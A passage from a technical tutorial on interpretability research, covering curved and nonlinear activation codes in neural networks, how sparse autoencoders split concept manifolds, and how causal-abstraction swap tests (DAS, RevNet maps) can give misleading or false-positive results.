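3. **Train a nonlinear probe, with controls.** Start with one small hidden layer. Train the same kind of probe on a randomised network, on random labels and on a simple description of the input, and hold back some combinations of inputs for testing. Report these scores beside the main one, along with the amount of training data. If the probe clearly beats the controls and the linear probes, the variable is nonlinearly decodable at that site. Showing that the network uses it takes an intervention.

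## Recognising curved, multidimensional and nonlinear codes

A variable that defeats an ordinary linear probe may still have a linear code, because it may need more than one direction. Researchers use the word "nonlinear" for this case and for two others:

- A multidimensional code spreads a variable over several directions. For example, a network might store a city's latitude along one direction and its longitude along another. No single projection gives the location, but two together do.
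- A curved code places activations on a curve or surface inside a linear subspace, such as a circle in a plane. Projections give a point's coordinates in the plane, but its position along the curve is a nonlinear function of them.
- A nonlinear code stores a variable so that no linear projection can read it, however many directions the probe uses.

Multidimensional and curved codes contradict the idea that every feature has its own direction, but they still occupy linear subspaces. Only a nonlinear code contradicts the broader linear representation hypothesis. Researchers have confused these two claims. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) first published their work on circular features as *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*. After a debate about what "linear" meant, they changed the title to *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*.

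### Circles for days and months

Two coordinates plotted together may be two separate features rather than one two-dimensional feature. Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into parts that are statistically independent or never active together. They give latitude and longitude as an example of independent parts. Dog breeds with one direction each would be an example of parts that are never active together.

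A circle fails both tests. Its coordinates aren't independent, because if a point's first coordinate is 1, its second must be 0. Both coordinates are also nonzero at almost every point. Rotating the axes changes neither result, because a circle looks the same after any rotation. Real activations never fit these definitions exactly, so Engels and colleagues measured how closely the activations fit them.

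One way to find candidate multidimensional features is to group SAE latents with similar decoder directions and reconstruct activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2, this revealed circles for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century, each in calendar order. Mistral 7B had circles for days and months. Interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B gave evidence that the models use these circles to work out, for example, which day comes two days after Monday.

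A linear probe can still extract a good deal of information from a circular code. If seven days are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, projecting onto Monday's direction gives 1 for Monday and at most 0.62 for any other day, so a threshold detects Monday perfectly. But no linear threshold in that plane can detect "Monday, Wednesday or Friday", because other days lie between them on the circle.

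### Steering along a curve

A curved code suggests steering along the curve instead of in a straight line. If an activation on the same circle is moved straight from Tuesday to Friday, the midpoint is only 0.22 from the centre, far from the activation for any day. A path along the circle stays at distance 1 and passes through Wednesday and Thursday.

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) compared the two paths in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What is four days after Monday?", averaged the layer-28 activations for each answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They fitted a second curve to the model's output probabilities. The table shows how well the distances between answers in the activations correlated with the distances between the same answers along the output curve.

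| Task | Distance along the activation curve | Straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|
| Days | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

Some of this agreement is to be expected because both curves pass through the letters in alphabetical order, so the distance between two letters along either curve grows with the number of letters between them.

The interventions are stronger evidence. Steering along the curve moved probability through neighbouring answers in order, while steering in a straight line made it jump between non-neighbouring answers and sometimes made an unrelated word more likely than any single day or month. Wurgaft and colleagues also searched for activations that would make the outputs follow their natural curve, and the resulting path bent the same way as the activation curve.

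These results show that a straight line can be a poor path between two values. They provide less evidence about the stretches between neighbouring days, because the researchers fitted the curve through the averages for each day and interpolated between them.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested those stretches in *Spokes, not a Ring*. In sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train", they moved the activation of the weekday token around the circle at layer 2 of Llama 3.1 8B. The output barely changed near each day and changed quickly between days, so moving the activation steadily changed the output in seven steps. The output changed more smoothly when they steered at layer 28, as Wurgaft and colleagues had. Gupta and colleagues expect layers that late to represent the model's predicted output more than the day itself.

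Gupta and colleagues also tested whether the points between days represent anything. Engels and colleagues had reported that early times shift a day's activation towards the previous day and late times towards the next. Gupta's team found the same shift, but it was at most 6.3 degrees, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

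Moving the activation halfway to the next day had almost no effect on the hour the model predicted after "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving it the same distance along a direction for late versus early times, outside the circle, shifted the prediction by one to two hours. Neither uncertainty between two days nor the weekdays in nearly 50,000 excerpts of web text filled the gaps between days on the circle.

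For weekdays, then, the evidence favours seven separate states arranged in a circle rather than a continuous scale. This may not hold for continuous quantities. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) steered a model's answers about when songs, films and books came out by adding vectors from a learned curve. Success depended heavily on the target year. The test also counted any answer within two years of the target as a success, so it couldn't show whether the model moved smoothly from one year to the next.

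### How sparse autoencoders cover a curve

An SAE can reconstruct a circle from linear directions in several ways. Four latents pointing along (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) can reconstruct every point on the circle, usually with two active at once. Seven latents, one for each day of the week, can reconstruct the seven points that represent the days with only one active at a time. Because SAE training encourages sparsity, it may favour the seven latents over the four.

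Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) study this choice in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, where "manifold" means roughly a smooth curve or surface. They distinguish three outcomes:

- In capture, a small fixed group of latents covers the whole structure.
- In shattering, each latent covers its own region and the regions barely overlap.
- In dilution, many latents cover overlapping regions and several are active at once.

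They first trained TopK SAEs on artificial mixtures of known shapes, including circles, spheres and Möbius strips. As they allowed more latents to be active, the SAEs went from shattering to capture and then to dilution.

They then trained five kinds of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. For known concepts such as temperature, colour and year, they added latents one at a time, always choosing the one that explained the most remaining variance. The explained variance levelled off only after they had used many more latents than the structure had dimensions, which indicates dilution. Among the latents for the year concept, some responded to a particular final digit, and so became active once a decade, while others carried information about the decade. Goodfire's summary of the work, *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, gives a temperature example in which one latent responds to cold weather and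 another to extreme heat.

A label such as "cold weather" can therefore be accurate and still describe only one end of a scale. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this also helps explain why SAEs trained with different seeds find different latents, since there are many ways to divide a curve into pieces. This is consistent with evidence that the subspaces SAEs find are more reproducible than individual latents. Local latents may still be a good description in some cases, such as one latent per day if weekdays really are seven separate states.

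Bhalla and colleagues propose analysing latents in groups, which they find from patterns of activity. They set sᵢ to 1 if latent i is active and −1 if it isn't, then fit an Ising model, originally a model of magnetism:

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

The first sum runs over pairs of latents. hᵢ accounts for how often latent i is active overall, and Jᵢⱼ measures how strongly latents i and j go together once the model has accounted for all the others. Jᵢⱼ tends to be positive for latents that jointly span a structure and negative for latents that cover separate regions of it, because when one of those is active the other usually isn't. A large Jᵢⱼ of either sign therefore suggests that the two latents belong to the same structure.

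In a small test with three latents for each of three concepts, this measure separated the concepts well, as did a simpler measure of how often latents were active together. Similarity between decoder directions, which Engels and colleagues had used, did not separate them well. The full method recovered structures for temperature, colour and political bias, and found a new one for measurement error in science. Bhalla and colleagues still regard it as a workaround. Latents that respond to several concepts make the groups less distinct, and the SAE was never trained to keep a curve together.

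### Onion codes

The clearest example of a nonlinear code comes from small recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and update a single hidden state. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) trained gated recurrent units (GRUs) to read up to nine random tokens and repeat them in order. The smallest networks stored each token's position in the size of the token's vector. The paper calls this an onion code because the network has to remove one token, like a layer of an onion, to read the next.

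Suppose token x has the vector (1, 0) and token y has (0, 1). The network adds the first token's vector at scale 1 and the second's at scale 0.1.

| Sequence | Hidden state | After subtracting the first token |
|---|---|---|
| xx | (1.1, 0) | (0.1, 0) |
| xy | (1, 0.1) | (0, 0.1) |
| yx | (0.1, 1) | (0.1, 0) |
| yy | (0, 1.1) | (0, 0.1) |

The first token is linearly readable, because it is x whenever the first coordinate exceeds 0.5. Any linear threshold for the second token gets at least one sequence wrong, because all four states lie on a straight line and the second token alternates between x and y as the first coordinate falls from 1.1 to 0. The first coordinate works like a decimal number whose units digit describes the first token and whose tenths digit describes the second.

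Once the network has subtracted the first token, the second is easy to read. The subtraction makes the procedure nonlinear because the vector to subtract depends on the first token. The GRUs did this subtraction by feeding each output back in as the next input.

Csordás and colleagues tested this explanation against two linear ones, in which the network keeps a separate subspace for each token or for each pair of adjacent tokens. For the linear explanations, they learned the subspaces, replaced their contents with values from another sequence and checked whether the network repeated the tokens it should. For the onion code, they learned a vector e for each token and a scale s for each position, then changed a token with

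h′ = h + s(e_new − e_old)

In the example, adding 0.1 × (1, −1) changes xy into xx. The scale in the real networks could differ between coordinates. The table shows how often each intervention worked.

| Hidden state size | Subspace per token | Subspace per pair | Onion code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
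| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

The onion intervention worked in networks of every size, including those with linear codes, so its success alone doesn't identify a nonlinear code. The case for a nonlinear code in the smallest networks also depends on both linear explanations failing. A poor search is unlikely to explain that failure, because the same method found linear subspaces in equally small networks that did not receive their own outputs as inputs. In networks of size 64, the onion intervention's accuracy fell to 21% when the researchers prevented the scale from adapting to the position.

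The number of available dimensions probably explains the difference. With 30 possible tokens and nine positions, a separate direction for each combination of token and position would mean fitting 270 directions into as few as 48 dimensions, while an onion code needs only 30 directions.

Neither linear nor MLP probes could decode the whole sequence at once from the networks of size 64, but probes that received their earlier predictions as inputs could decode it. A nonlinear probe can therefore miss a nonlinear code if its design doesn't suit how the network decodes it.

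### Combining roles and fillers

An onion code ties a token to its position by multiplying the token's vector by a number. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues argue that neural networks often multiply it by another vector instead. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) starts from a problem with adding up word vectors, which is that "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" get the same sum. They propose that a network combines each word, called a filler, with its position, called a role:

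h = W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

The symbol ⊗ is the tensor product, a table of the products of each entry of the filler vector f with each entry of the role vector r. The matrix W and offset b turn the sum of these tables into an activation vector.

Suppose "cats" is (1, 2), "dogs" is (3, 1), the subject role is (1, 1) and the object role is (1, −1). Leaving out the verb, W and b, the two sentences become these tables:

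| Sentence | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| Cats chase dogs | 4, −2 | 3, 1 |
| Dogs chase cats | 4, 2 | 3, −1 |

Averaging the two columns gives the subject, and halving their difference gives the object. In the first sentence, the subject is (1, 2), or "cats", and the object is (3, 1), or "dogs". Both calculations are fixed weighted sums, so this multidimensional code can be read linearly even though the network combines roles and fillers by multiplication.

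Linear reading is exact only if the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. The onion example fits the same formula, with the single numbers 1 and 0.1 as its roles. One is a multiple of the other, so linear reading fails.

To test the proposal, McCoy and colleagues choose a set of roles, fit the formula to a network's activations and replace those activations with the formula's output. If the network still gives the right answers, the formula has kept the information needed to produce them. They did this for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, code and grammar, replacing the activations for the variable part of the input at every layer. With the best roles, average accuracy on each task stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the unmodified model's accuracy.

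They then edited individual parts. For example, they removed "polite" as a description of the object in "The economists stopped the polite tourists" and added it back as a description of the subject. The model then behaved as if the input had been "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Across 31 types of edit, the average success rate was 90.3%. Editing only a word's own activations was usually enough to change the word but worked much less well for changing its role, which suggests that information about structure is spread over many tokens.

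A linear account could explain much of this if every combination, such as "cats as subject", had its own unrelated direction. To test this, McCoy and colleagues left some combinations out when fitting the formula. If the directions were unrelated, the formula could not predict the missing combinations better than chance. It did so for most of the small networks, and for language models' activations at the full stop after a list or sentence.

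The evidence comes from short, templated inputs, and the researchers supplied the roles. A set of roles may contain distinctions that the network doesn't make, so a good fit shows that the formula is sufficient, but not that the network uses those exact roles.

### Do pretrained language models use nonlinear codes?

Geiger, Harding and Icard wrote in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (August 2025) that no pretrained large language model was known to store a causal variable in a nonlinear code. A causal variable here is one that the network uses to produce its output. They mentioned the onion codes and Othello-GPT, but the networks in both cases learned narrow tasks from scratch, and relabelling the discs had already made the Othello board linearly readable.

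Later work has not clearly changed the answer. The curves in Llama 3.1 8B lie in linear subspaces, and Wurgaft and colleagues reduced the activations to 64 linear dimensions before fitting their curves. The role-filler code can be read linearly.

Arad and colleagues reported gains from nonlinear distributed alignment search (DAS), but these are weak evidence of a nonlinear code because Sutter and colleagues proved that unrestricted maps can fit any algorithm. The gains also did not extend to the carried digit in addition, where a simpler nonlinear variant scored 53% and ordinary DAS scored 54%.

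Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) challenge linearity in a different way in *Patches of Nonlinearity*. They gave OLMo 2 models an instruction, such as naming an animal's typical colour, and copied the residual activation at the instruction's last token into a run without the instruction. Copying it at two layers together often improved the model's ability to find the answer by more than the sum of the gains from copying it at each layer alone.

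This shows that the model uses the information nonlinearly, but the model may still store it linearly. Suppose a ReLU unit computes ReLU(u + v − 1), where u and v are projections of the activations at two layers. If each is 0.6 when present and 0 otherwise, the unit outputs 0 when only one is present and 0.2 when both are. A linear probe can still read each one perfectly. Bigoulaeva and colleagues report that linear boundaries can separate the activations for different instructions.

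A convincing example of a nonlinear code in a pretrained model would need evidence like that for the small GRUs, where linear interventions failed, a specific nonlinear one worked, and controls made it unlikely that a poor search explained the linear failures. The lack of such an example is only weak evidence that pretrained models have no nonlinear codes, because most causal methods test only for linear ones. Csordás and colleagues suspect that language models may face similar pressure to compress, since they handle a huge number of features in a relatively small residual stream. But an onion code gives access to tokens only in a fixed order, which suits repeating a list better than most of what a language model does.

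## Testing a level by swapping activations between inputs

Causal abstraction is a framework for testing whether a network computes its answer in the way a particular algorithm would, which neither probing nor steering shows. The researcher writes down an algorithm, works out what it would output if one intermediate value came from a different input, and checks whether the network gives the same output when part of its activation comes from that input. The result depends on which parts of the activation the researcher may swap, and this choice sets the level of representation.

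### The procedure

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, tested small networks on hierarchical equality, a task that psychologists use to study relational reasoning. The input is four objects, and the correct output is the truth value of

(x₁ = x₂) = (x₃ = x₄)

The output is true for A, A, B, B, because both pairs match, and for A, B, C, D, because neither does. It is false for A, B, C, C. The test has four steps:

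1. **Hypothesise an algorithm.** The obvious one computes the left equality and the right equality, then compares them. Another computes only the left equality and does everything else in one final step. A third just copies x₁ and leaves all the work to the final step. All three are correct on every input, so the network's accuracy can't tell them apart.
2. **Work out what a swap should do.** Take A, B, C, C as the base input and D, D, E, F as the source input. The correct output is false for both. If the left equality comes from the source and the right equality from the base, both are true, so the algorithm outputs true.
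3. **Make the same swap in the network.** Choose a site and an alignment map φ, an invertible function that turns an activation into new coordinates. Assign a block of these coordinates to each variable. Apply φ to the base and source activations, replace the base's "left equality" block with the source's, apply φ⁻¹ and let the network finish from there.
4. **Compare the outputs.** Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

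Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns φ by gradient descent. It keeps the network's weights fixed and trains φ on many swaps to raise the probability that the network gives to the algorithm's output. The researcher still has to choose the layer and the size of each block.

A network with two neurons, also from Geiger and colleagues, shows why the map matters. Its inputs are two bits, and it computes

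h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂ and h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

A network rotates two input bits by 20 degrees counterclockwise to get the activations of two neurons, h₁ and h₂. It outputs true if h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1.8, which happens only when both bits are 1. The hypothesis is that the network stores the two bits separately and then checks that both are 1. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, swapping the first bit should change the output to true. Replacing the base's h₁ with the source's gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the output stays false. If a function φ first undoes the rotation, the new coordinates are the two bits, and swapping the first one changes the output to true.

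There are 16 possible pairs of base and source inputs. Swapping neuron 1 gives the right output for 15 of them, an IIA of 94%, while swapping the rotated coordinate gives the right output for all 16. The algorithm outputs false after 12 of the 16 swaps, so a network that always output false would score 75%, which makes the 94% less impressive than it sounds.

### The choice of map is the choice of level

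If φ is the identity, so that φ(h) = h, each block is a set of neurons. The researcher then has to search for the right set, for example by repeatedly adding the neuron that helps most.

If φ multiplies the activation by an orthogonal matrix, each block is a linear subspace. For a block with one dimension, along the unit vector r, the swap is

h′ = h_base + r(r·h_source − r·h_base)

This replaces the base's projection onto r with the source's and leaves everything perpendicular to r unchanged.

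For nonlinear codes, φ can be a reversible network, or RevNet. Each of its layers splits the coordinates into two halves, u and v, and computes

u′ = u + F(v) and v′ = v + G(u′)

F and G can be any small neural networks. Inverting the layer takes only subtraction, first v = v′ − G(u′) and then u = u′ − F(v). Adding layers or widening F and G makes the map more flexible and keeps it invertible. The three kinds of map correspond to the three hypotheses about how networks store information.

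Geiger and colleagues used linear maps on a network with three layers of 16 hidden units. The table gives the IIA for blocks of eight dimensions. Chance is 50%.

| Algorithm | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute both equalities | 100% | 57% | 50% |
| Compute the left equality | 90% | 56% | 50% |
| Copy the first object | 52% | 53% | 51% |

The best alignment found using groups of neurons reached only 73% for both equalities in layer 1. The equalities therefore seem to occupy separate subspaces there, but not separate neurons. These figures are the best of three runs, measured on the swaps used for training, so they could be somewhat too high.

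It can be unclear what a block contains even when its IIA is high. Geiger and colleagues searched inside the "left equality" block for a smaller block that held the first object, and got an IIA of 51%, so the larger block seemed to hold the relation and not the objects. The result differed for a BERT model that judges whether one sentence entails another. A block for whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal", had an IIA of 100%, but a smaller block inside it held the identity of the first word, with an IIA of up to 98%. The larger block apparently stored the two words, from which later layers could compute the relation.

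### How a nonlinear map can supply the missing step

Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a circuit that shows what a nonlinear map can add. The circuit stores one bit for the left equality and another for the final answer, which it computes directly from the four objects. It outputs the answer bit and never uses the left equality bit. It doesn't store the right equality.

Now let φ keep the left-equality bit and replace the answer bit with one that is 1 if the two original bits agree and 0 otherwise. This new bit always equals the right equality, because the answer is true exactly when the two equalities agree. In the earlier example, the base A, B, C, C has the stored bits (0, 0), which φ turns into (0, 1). Taking the left equality from the source gives (1, 1). Inverting φ then gives a left equality of 1 and an answer of 1, so the circuit outputs true, as the algorithm does.

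Every other swap works too, so the IIA for "compute both equalities" is 100%. But changing the stored left equality alone would never change the output. The swap works because φ⁻¹ rewrites the answer bit. No orthogonal map of the two bits makes every swap work.

The problem is that φ mixes the two variables. Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) prove in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* that, for a fixed set of blocks, any invertible change of coordinates within a block preserves every algorithm aligned with those blocks. Reordering the coordinates does too, as long as the researcher tracks where each block has gone. The three also prove that any other invertible change breaks at least one such algorithm, though it may preserve others.

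Their example replaces x₁ with x₁ XOR x₂. Setting x₁ to 0 then means copying x₂ into the new first coordinate rather than setting that coordinate to a fixed value. In practice, two researchers whose maps differ only within blocks are making the same claim, so the individual coordinates inside a block need no interpretation. But the theorem doesn't determine which blocks to start with.

### Why unrestricted maps fit any algorithm

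Sutter and colleagues prove that if φ can be any invertible function at each layer, every algorithm for a task can be aligned perfectly with every network that solves it. The proof makes five assumptions:

- It is possible to list the inputs one by one, even if the list never ends. This is true of text and digital images.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that would make the network produce it.
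- The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own coordinate, in the right order, with at least one coordinate to spare in each layer.
- The network gives the correct output for every input.

These are fairly weak assumptions for a language model that has learned the task. Sutter and colleagues also prove that, if we ignore rounding, a transformer with random weights almost certainly maps different inputs to different activations.

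The proof essentially turns φ into a lookup table. Suppose we number the inputs and consider a layer with two coordinates, one assigned to the left equality and a spare one. Since each input produces a different activation, φ can send the activation for input 3 to (3, 3) and the one for input 8 to (8, 8). Either coordinate now identifies the whole input, so the one assigned to the left equality contains enough information to determine whether that equality holds.

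If input 3 is the base and input 8 is the source, the swap gives (8, 3). No input produces this pair, so we can choose which activation φ⁻¹ maps it to. If the algorithm would output true with the left equality from input 8 and everything else from input 3, we choose an activation from which the network outputs true.

There are always enough suitable activations. A small enough change to an activation leaves the network's top output the same, so each output has a region of activations containing more points than there are swaps on the list. We can extend the construction to algorithms with several steps by repeating it layer by layer and using the spare coordinate to carry the input's number forward.

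The network contributes very little to this result. It has to keep the inputs distinct and be able to produce each output, while φ computes the correct output. A linear map can't do this in general, because its values on a few activations determine its values on all their weighted sums. For 16 neurons, an orthogonal matrix has only 120 free parameters, whereas the lookup table can have unlimited entries.

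### What happens when researchers train the maps

Training may fail to find a map even when one has been proven to exist, so Sutter and colleagues repeated the hierarchical equality experiment with all three kinds of map, again on a network with three layers of 16 hidden units. They trained the maps on 1.28 million swaps and measured IIA on 10,000 new ones.

Neurons generally gave the lowest IIA. With linear maps, IIA for the two algorithms that compute equalities fell substantially in the third layer, whereas Geiger and colleagues had seen it fall in the second. A researcher who saw only the linear results might conclude that the network computes the equalities early on and no longer keeps them separate by the third layer. With a more flexible map, a ten-layer RevNet, IIA was nearly perfect in every layer, so those results did not show where the network used the equalities.

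They also tried networks with random weights, which can't do the task. The most complex map still reached an IIA of over 80%. The theorem doesn't cover these networks because it assumes that the network's own answers are correct. That assumption matters when a swap changes nothing, such as when an input is swapped with itself. Most swaps in the experiment combined two different inputs, so φ could determine the resulting activation.

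A more worrying result comes from networks whose algorithm the researchers had chosen. The task was to compute

((x₁ = x₂) and (x₃ = x₄)) or ((x₃ = x₄) and (x₅ = x₆))

One algorithm computes the two bracketed parts and joins them with "or". Another uses the equivalent form (x₃ = x₄) and ((x₁ = x₂) or (x₅ = x₆)). Sutter and colleagues trained one network to hold the intermediate values of the first algorithm in its second layer, and another to hold those of the second algorithm.

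| Algorithm the network learned | Linear IIA for that algorithm | Linear IIA for the other | Nonlinear IIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Or" last | about 100% | about 75% | nearly 100% for both |
| "And" last | about 100% | about 65% | about 100% for both |

Swapping activations identified the right algorithm in both networks with linear maps, but couldn't distinguish the two with nonlinear maps. This is a stronger objection to flexible maps than the result from random networks, because these networks had learned the task and comparing them with random ones would not expose the error.

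In the hierarchical equality task, the algorithm "copy the first object" did not fit even with the RevNet, and its accuracy stayed near 50%. Sutter and colleagues checked 1.28 million inputs and found no two with the same activation, so the activations still contained the information about the first object. When they trained the RevNet on only 1,000 swaps, it got over 99% of those right, but with the full training set it never exceeded 55%, even on the swaps it was trained on. The RevNet probably lacked the capacity to separate so many activations. By the third layer, the closest pair of activations with the same two equalities was about 45 times closer together than the closest pair with different equalities, compared with a ratio of only about two in the inputs.

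The same thing happened in language models. Sutter and colleagues used Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters on a task called indirect object identification. In the prompt "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", for example, the right answer is "Juana". Their algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is named first or second, and uses it to choose the other name. They swapped half the new coordinates at the middle layer.

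Only the two larger models learned the task, but a RevNet reached near-perfect IIA on randomly initialised models of every size. Its IIA was lower on the fully trained versions of the two smallest models than on their random versions. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task at around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer RevNet had near-perfect IIA throughout the model's training. RevNets with one or two layers reached perfect IIA only later. The linear map's IIA rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy.

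### Can anything rule out the misleading maps?

Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't guarantee that a map can be learned from limited data or will work on new inputs. They compare the map in the proof to an extreme form of overfitting. Geiger, Harding and Icard emphasize this limitation, noting that even multilayer reversible networks failed to learn the necessary maps. Those networks did fail on "copy the first object", but for the equality algorithms and the random Pythia models they learned maps that scored highly on unseen swaps, so an ordinary test set is not enough protection.

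The choice of what to hold out of the training data matters more. The Pythia test sentences were new, but the names in them could also appear in the training data. When Sutter and colleagues used separate names for training and testing, the RevNet no longer found an alignment in the random model with 410 million parameters. On the trained model, the RevNet's IIA was still perfect and the linear map's was reasonably high. The map for the random model had probably learned to handle particular names, while the trained model could handle names in general.

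This is good evidence that testing on new kinds of input can expose a misleading map, but it doesn't always do so. In the equality task, the objects are random vectors, so the test objects were already new, and random networks still scored over 80%. A harder test might draw the vectors from a different range. In the networks trained to use a known algorithm, the wrong algorithm also fitted new inputs.

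Another response is to limit the map's complexity. The results partly support this, since tests with linear maps identified the right algorithm when it was known, and a test with a ten-layer RevNet still ruled out "copy the first object". But nobody has a principled way to set the limit. This is the old dispute about how flexible a probe should be, with IIA in place of probe accuracy. A limit that excludes every random network might also exclude a real nonlinear code. Requiring a linear map isn't a complete safeguard either. The linear map's IIA sometimes exceeded Pythia's own accuracy, which suggests that the map had partly learned the task itself, and linear maps can produce false positives in other ways too.

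Sutter and colleagues recommend choosing the type of map case by case. They suggest using linear maps when there is independent reason to think a variable is encoded linearly. Otherwise, the researcher has to weigh the map's accuracy against its complexity. They find it intuitive that the Pythia model stores the variable linearly, because the result with linear maps tracks the model's performance, but they say they can't justify that inference formally.

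Geiger, Harding and Icard look instead to what it means to represent something. They connect the theorem to an old problem in philosophy, which is that almost any object can be said to run almost any program if any mapping between physical states and computational states counts. David Chalmers and others replied that the mapping must also respect causes and effects. The theorem shows that this isn't enough, because φ can be chosen to meet that requirement too.

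Geiger, Harding and Icard use "represents" in the strict sense, which requires the system to use the information, and they also require that the representation can be wrong. Requiring use would exclude a random network, because it doesn't perform the task. This requirement is less helpful for a trained network, because they define what a part represents largely by its causal role, and φ determines what the parts are. Under their definition, even the circuit that never uses its left-equality bit can represent the left equality in an indirect sense.

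They accept that any successful map shows that the network implements the algorithm, because we can use the map to control the output. But they don't think every such claim explains much, since a good explanation should also predict what the network will do with new kinds of input. For example, if a child solves hierarchical equality with shapes and faces by comparing two judgements of sameness, we can expect the child to solve it with shapes and arrows too. They cite Huang and co-authors, who found that locating variables with linear maps helped predict how language models would behave on variants of a task, such as a question about prices in a different currency.

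This makes the representation argument depend on generalisation again. It also suggests a better test than held-out IIA alone, which is to use the algorithm to predict where the unmodified network will succeed or fail on unfamiliar inputs, then check those predictions. The map can't affect the network's behaviour in this test, because the network runs without it.

### What to report

A single IIA says little without the complexity of the map and the score the same procedure gets on a random network. A useful report gives both as a curve or table, like this one with invented numbers for a task where chance is 50%:

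| Map | Trained network | Random network | Trained network, rival algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 61% | 50% | 57% |
| Linear | 94% | 53% | 68% |
| One-layer RevNet | 97% | 66% | 85% |
| Eight-layer RevNet | 100% | 98% | 99% |

The linear row supports the claim that the variable occupies a linear subspace. The last row has the highest score but doesn't support any claim. If the linear map had scored 55% on the trained network and the one-layer RevNet had still scored 97%, the results would suggest a nonlinear code, provided the gaps to the random network and the rival algorithm held on new kinds of input.

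The random network should have the same architecture as the trained one, and its maps should get the same block sizes, training data and tuning. The network's width matters even for linear maps. When Geiger and colleagues used DAS on random networks, it couldn't raise IIA in small ones, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input. Reporting the network's accuracy without any swap also helps, since an IIA above that level may mean that the map is doing part of the task.

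A low score can also mislead, because the map may not have been trained well enough. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map for the random 31-million-parameter model, the loss stayed flat between about 4,000 and 6,000 steps and then dropped suddenly. A researcher who stopped at 5,000 steps would have reported a failure. Sutter and colleagues also found no alignment for one of five training seeds of the 410-million-parameter model, even though that model had learned the task. They suspect that they had not trained the map well enough. Reporting both the average and the best result across several seeds makes such failures easier to recognise.

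## Linear interventions that give false positives

Sutter and colleagues proved that unrestricted maps fit any algorithm, but their proof relies on lookup tables, which a restriction to linear maps rules out. A linear swap can still make a network behave as if it followed an algorithm that it doesn't follow. This happens when the swap reads one property of the input and writes along a direction that controls something else, which creates a link that the network never uses on its own.

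### Making gender control the verb

Suppose a network stores the gender and number of a sentence's subject in two coordinates. "The man" is stored as (−1, 1) and "the woman" as (1, 1). The verb is plural when the second coordinate is negative, so gender has no effect on it.

Now take the absurd hypothesis that feminine subjects cause plural verbs. To test it, we could use the alignment map

φ(g, n) = (g, 1.5g + n)

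and swap the first new coordinate. With "the man" as the base and "the woman" as the source, the new coordinates are (−1, −0.5) and (1, 2.5). The swap gives (1, −0.5), and inverting φ turns this into (1, −2). The second coordinate is negative, so the verb becomes plural, as the hypothesis predicts.

The swap works because φ has different reading and writing directions. For any invertible linear map, swapping one coordinate gives

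h′ = h_base + (r·(h_source − h_base))w

Here r is the reading direction (1, 0) and w is the writing direction (1, −1.5). The gender difference along r is 2, so the swap adds 2 × (1, −1.5) to the base, which changes the number as well as the gender.

| Base | Source | Result | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| The man | The woman | (1, −2) | Plural |
| The woman | The man | (−1, 4) | Singular |
| The man | The man | (−1, 1) | Singular |
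| The woman | The woman | (1, 1) | Singular |

The last row shows that the hypothesis is false. Swapping an input with itself changes nothing, so the network still uses a singular verb after "the woman". This check would not expose a false hypothesis that agrees with the network's ordinary behaviour.

Requiring φ to be a rotation helps because it makes the reading and writing directions the same vector. In this example, the best rotation only moves the number from 1 to 0, which isn't enough to make the verb plural. But if the network stored gender as −2 and 2, swapping along (1, −1)/√2 would turn (−2, 1) into (0, −1), and the verb would be plural again.

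### The subspace illusion and the reply to it

A swap along a vector changes the output only if the two inputs differ along the vector and moving along it affects the output. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that these two properties can come from unrelated parts of the vector. These are a disconnected part, which varies with the input but never affects the output, and a dormant part, which could affect the output but hardly varies on real inputs.

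Their toy network turns a number x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second plus the third. The first hidden unit is disconnected from the output, the second is dormant, and the third carries x to the output. If the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, swapping the third unit gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5. Swapping along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 gives (3, 2, 1), which also produces 5 but doesn't change the third unit.

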